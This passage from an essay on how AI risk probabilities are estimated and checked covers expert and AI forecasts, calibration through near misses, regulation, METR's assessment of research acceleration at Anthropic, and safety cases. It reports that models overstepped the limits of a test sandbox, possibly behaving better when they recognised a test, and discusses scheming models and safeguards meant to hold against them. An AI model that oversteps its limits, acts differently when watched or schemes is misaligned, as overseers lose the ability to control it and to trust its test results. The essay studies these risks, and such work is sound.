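The experts' figure for 2030 is 30 times the superforecasters' earlier figure. If no catastrophe happens by then, their Brier scores will differ by only about 0.000009, which is little evidence of whose judgement was better.

The experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast AI advances, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed in November. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Someone who accepts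 the experts' reasoning about danger but is sure that progress will be rapid should use their 1% estimate for 2030 instead of their 0.3%.

How a survey defines catastrophe matters as much as which experts it asks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that the survey counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. The much lower figure of 0.3% by 2030 uses the institute's threshold of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths.

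The institute is loose about definitions in its own announcement too. It treats Dario Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he specified neither extinction nor a date in his answer.

The case for trusting AIRO rests mainly on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was a specialised system from the company Cassi AI that combines several models and a search process. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that this compares improving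 AI systems with a fixed human baseline.

Even full parity on ForecastBench would not show that the models are good at judging catastrophes. Its questions come from prediction markets and data series such as share prices, so researchers soon learn the answers. AIRO also asks how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Alexander reports that when the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

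The estimates from AIRO's models also differ from one another, ranging for 2050 from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Those two companies made all four models used at the launch, so the median is hardly an independent check on what either company believes.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of research judgement, gives another reason for caution. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, and AI models predicted which of two proposals a researcher preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 performed near chance. The margin of error was about ten percentage points for each model, so the gap between models and humans is clearer than the ranking of the models.

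Baig and colleagues also found that a model's stated probability could change by up to 25 percentage points when they reversed the order of the two proposals. A probability that changes this much for an irrelevant reason is unlikely to express a settled belief. Human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and 59% of the time when they reported strong confidence. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement on the strongly held judgements rose to 68%. Companies that ask staff for their first impressions of a risk may therefore collect a lot of noise, as Anthropic's survey of 16 staff probably did.

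Judging proposals is different from estimating risk, and the test counts a researcher's preference as the right answer. But the test covers one part of reviewing a safety case, which is judging whether a plan for investigating a danger is good.

### Forecasting events that can be checked

A developer can forecast whether smaller events will happen within months. Karger and colleagues recommend groups of early-warning signs that are each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another, so that each adds information. For an AI developer, these signs could include security incidents, dangerous-capability test results and safeguard failures. In February 2026, for example, someone could have asked Anthropic's staff how likely it was that a safeguard described in their risk report was partly switched off, as the biology filters in fact were.

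Forecasts of moderately rare events can test whether a safety team is overconfident. Suppose RobotCorp's team names 100 unrelated things that could go wrong in the next year and gives each a 5% chance. If the team is calibrated, about five of them should happen, and 15 or more would happen less than once in 7,000 years. So if 15 happen, bad luck is a poor explanation, and there is good reason to distrust the team's smaller probabilities too. If five happen, the team is probably well calibrated at 5%, but its estimates of 1 in 100,000 may still be badly wrong.

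Near misses can test a much lower figure, such as RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000. Suppose that during the three months the figure covers, dangerous code gets past the checks and reaches a robot three times, and each time only a mechanical limit prevents a death. If the company thinks the limit fails 1 time in 50, it should have expected 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 deaths from these events, about 600 times its claim. The claim now looks untenable, although nobody was hurt. The American nuclear regulator has used this principle since 1979 to calculate how close operating faults brought plants to a core melt. A record without near misses is weaker evidence that a low figure is right, since a catastrophe may happen without warning.

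The expert panel estimated the chance of a larger event of this kind, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that it would happen by 2050. Assuming that it happened, experts gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031, or about 15% overall. Five years of experience will test the 15% forecast far better than the 0.3% forecast for a catastrophe.

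A forecast can include how much new AI capabilities would change the risk of a disaster. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If models gain those abilities, experts who still say 0.3% are contradicting their earlier answer unless they can point to something else that has changed. Researchers can therefore use the test results to check whether experts update as they said they would, but not whether 1.5% is correct.

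Intermediate events settle disputes only if the two sides expect different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

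Suppose both groups agree that a certain alarming test result has a 50% chance if AI is going to cause such a catastrophe and a 5% chance if it isn't. The concerned group should then give the result a 14% chance, and the sceptics about 5%. If it occurs, it favours the concerned group's view by less than 3 to 1, although the groups' odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 200. The result would raise the concerned group's estimate to about 71% and the sceptics' to 1.2%, widening the gap between them in percentage points.

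Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a first serious accident. Some members of the expert panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. That belief can be partly tested by watching how governments respond. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. A forecaster who had expected governments to act was broadly right but gets no credit for the suspension.

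Beliefs about dangers that nobody has listed are the hardest to test with forecasts, because no one can write a question about a specific unlisted danger in advance. A developer can still forecast how many incidents of an unfamiliar kind it will record next year. Repeated surprises would show that its list of dangers was too short, but the count would not show how severe the next surprise could be.

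## What can a regulator or the public conclude from a stated probability?

Most people who have to judge a developer's risk figure have never seen the system's logs or talked to its engineers. The conclusions they can draw depend on where the figure came from. RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 could be a bound from tests, the result of a theorem, or what its executives believe after considering all the evidence, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Developers also publish comparisons between models, which don't require an absolute figure.

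### Bounds, comparisons, theorems and beliefs

Suppose a model gets through 1.3 million replayed conversations, as many as OpenAI's researchers used, without showing a certain fault. That supports an upper bound of about 1 in 430,000 on the fault's rate per conversation. A regulator can, for example, repeat the test, or write the figure into a licence and penalise the developer if its logs later show a higher rate. The bound applies to the rate per conversation, not to the chance that the fault ever occurs. At a rate just under the bound, a billion conversations would produce about 2,300 cases, even if nobody was trying to cause them.

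Comparing two models' rates can help someone choose between them, even without knowing how dangerous either one is. Claude Mythos 5.2 overstepped the limits of Anthropic's test sandbox about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5 did, so a customer choosing between them for the same job has a good reason to prefer the newer model. That reason is weaker if the newer model behaved well partly because the sandbox looked like a test. The customer also can't conclude that the newer model will do less harm in total. If people gave it 15 times as many tasks and the test rates held in real use, it would overstep its limits more times in total than the older model did.

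When a developer offers a theorem, outsiders don't have to trust the developer's reasoning, because anyone competent can check the proof. They can concentrate on the assumptions, and if one is false, they can reject the conclusion for that system. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues gives an upper limit on the probability of harm if the true theory of the AI system is among those considered. That condition matters most, and no proof can establish it for a deployed model. A press release announcing "a mathematically proven limit on harm" would leave it out.

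A stated degree of belief is testimony rather than a measurement. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, outsiders learn what someone with unusual access thinks. They can ask whether the figure fits what Hubinger says and does elsewhere, and how good Hubinger's earlier forecasts were. A colleague with the same access could say 1% without either of them having made a mistake, since they may have started from different priors. A regulator who relies on such a figure is therefore trusting the judgment of the person who gave it.

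### What the rules require

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the European Union's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from its model, in either words or numbers. It must also set criteria for which risks it will accept, compare its estimates with them, and use the result to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model.

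The criteria are risk tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on what the model can do, and fixed in advance. A company therefore can't relax its standard after seeing its test results. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable. If RobotCorp sets a lax standard in January and keeps to it in June, it has complied. An outsider can conclude that the company followed its own rule, but not that the rule was a good one. California's SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whatever the level of risk.

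In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still described risk with verbal ratings and capability levels, and did not compare their models against a published maximum probability of catastrophe.

### Should developers publish their numbers anyway?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say they think AI developers should state how much remaining risk they would accept and how they would estimate it. They reviewed the safety policies of five companies, the latest from March 2025, and found that none did either. The paper is in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, but it presents only their own views.

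Collman and colleagues want such a policy to state the chance that the developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that it fails to notice when a model has one, the chance that it can't provide adequate safeguards, and how much risk is left after all the safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time made no commitments about highly persuasive models, because the company thought nobody understood the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poor understanding of the risk doesn't justify leaving it out, though a well-supported claim that it is below some percentage would.

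They expect the companies' probabilities to be poorly justified and see this as a reason to publish them, because critics could then show where the estimates are wrong. The Space Shuttle's history supports this argument. Feynman could ridicule NASA managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a Shuttle by working out what it implied, which nobody could have done if the managers had only called the Shuttle "safe".

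Even guesses can be checked against one another. Suppose RobotCorp puts the chance that it has missed a dangerous capability at 5%, and the total risk at 1 in 10,000. Harm can then follow from a missed capability at most 1 time in 500, since

0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001.

A critic could ask why the company is so sure that a capability it knows nothing about would be almost harmless.

A stated probability is harder to defend as a trigger for halting development. Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, a company whose staff honestly estimated 2 in 10,000 would have to stop, while a rival with a riskier system and more optimistic staff could carry on. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI without settling them, much as American nuclear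 regulators use calculated risks. That reduces the reward for optimistic estimates, but it also lets a company set aside an inconvenient one. One remedy would be to let companies exceed a threshold only if they publish their reasons.

### A conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic has one numerical threshold, but it concerns the speed of AI progress, not the probability of harm. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible explanation for the speed-up.

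Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

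The public wording, "not yet", was true of the central estimate. But few readers would have guessed from it that someone whose best estimate is 1.97, and who thinks that estimate is probably a little high, might still see a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

METR then examined the question itself. From August 12 to October 29, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. The table shows the main figures METR could publish, each comparing the recent pace of improvement with an earlier one.

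| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team, for well-specified tasks | about 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index under other assumptions | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 | – |

The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted evidence included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged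 that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Even the headline figure doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% higher than the rate in METR's comparison period, METR's factor of 2 would be only 1.67 under the policy. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

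METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

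Such a forecast depends on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that one of METR's central conclusions is that no bottlenecks have been observed, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A reader who doubts that conclusion can't find the step that might be wrong, and can only trust METR a little less overall.

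Agreement between experts is also hard to interpret if you can't see their evidence. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and two experts each report that their evidence favours "yes" by 10 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the odds become 100 to 1, or 99%, but if they looked at the same evidence, the odds are only 10 to 1, or 91%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He and METR both drew on Anthropic's internal data, so the second opinion probably adds little, but outsiders can't calculate how much it adds.

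The redacted material might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. But METR's team was not unanimous, and other scientists might have sided with the minority if they had seen the same material.

### Publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argues against relying on verdicts. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants developers and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't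 lying, but they could make the difficult scientific judgements themselves.

Cotra expects several benefits. Competitors could copy each other's safety methods and find out whether they work. Scientists who gain little from faster development could take part in setting standards. People could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is hard to do from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the assessment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures help readers judge METR's incentives, but not whether it weighed the hidden evidence well.

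Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the opposite arrangement, in which the company gives selected evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its reason is that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Those redactions protect Anthropic's lead, but they may also serve safety, since anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want every laboratory to learn how to go faster.

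The evaluator's access is also limited. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the published verdict does not cover it.

A regulator can conclude more than the public can, because it can read confidential material without publishing it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of having the report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. This would answer most of Anthropic's objection to disclosure. The public would still have to trust somebody's judgement, but it would be that of a regulator instead of an evaluator who depends on the company for access.

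Cotra's proposal and that of Collman and colleagues make up for each other's weaknesses. Readers need the stated probability to learn what the developer believes and the evidence to learn why. Publishing both would show whether people disagree about the evidence or about what they believed before seeing it, although people with very different priors can still disagree widely after reading the same results.

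### If developers can't show that the risk is low

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that developers will have a convincing low figure to publish. He defines a high-assurance safety case as one that outsiders can audit and that puts existential risk very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the whole life of the company. In early 2025 he estimated that if, within four years, companies built AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, they would have less than a 20% chance of producing such safety cases in time. The new forecasts for 2027 concern a somewhat different milestone, but they make it more likely that companies will build such AI within his four years.

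One obstacle is that the company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states. Another is scheming. Greenblatt thought it perhaps 15% likely that all the evidence would look favourable enough to lower his probability of scheming to around 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction, for example from safeguards that work even if the model is scheming. He thought it about 40% likely that even a tenfold reduction of this kind would be impossible or too burdensome.

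Greenblatt also specifies that the probability has to be below 0.25% according to safety researchers whom companies and governments respect and with whom he roughly agrees, because people with other priors would arrive at very different figures. A law that only required "a risk below 0.25%" would leave open whose estimate counts, so a developer could meet it by asking its most optimistic staff.

A developer may correctly believe that its system is probably safe but be unable to show it. Greenblatt points out that an 80% chance of safety may be much easier to achieve than a strong safety case in 80% of the possible situations. If a company has no high-assurance safety case, outsiders can conclude that nobody has shown the risk to be low, but not that the risk is high.

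Collman and colleagues want the company to stop at that point. Greenblatt expects companies to carry on, because a pause of several years would end their chances of competing. He also thinks a company more responsible than its rivals often should carry on, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from the others. He is therefore less interested in tests that can only support a safety case, because they do little good if nobody acts on a bad result. He would rather researchers looked for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, which is close to what Cotra wants.

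Greenblatt thinks companies would probably not pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk every year. If so, outsiders can't infer from a model's release that its developer believes the risk is small. Publishing a 5% estimate would give a regulator a much stronger reason to intervene than a rating of "low" does, so a developer is unlikely to publish one unless the law requires it.
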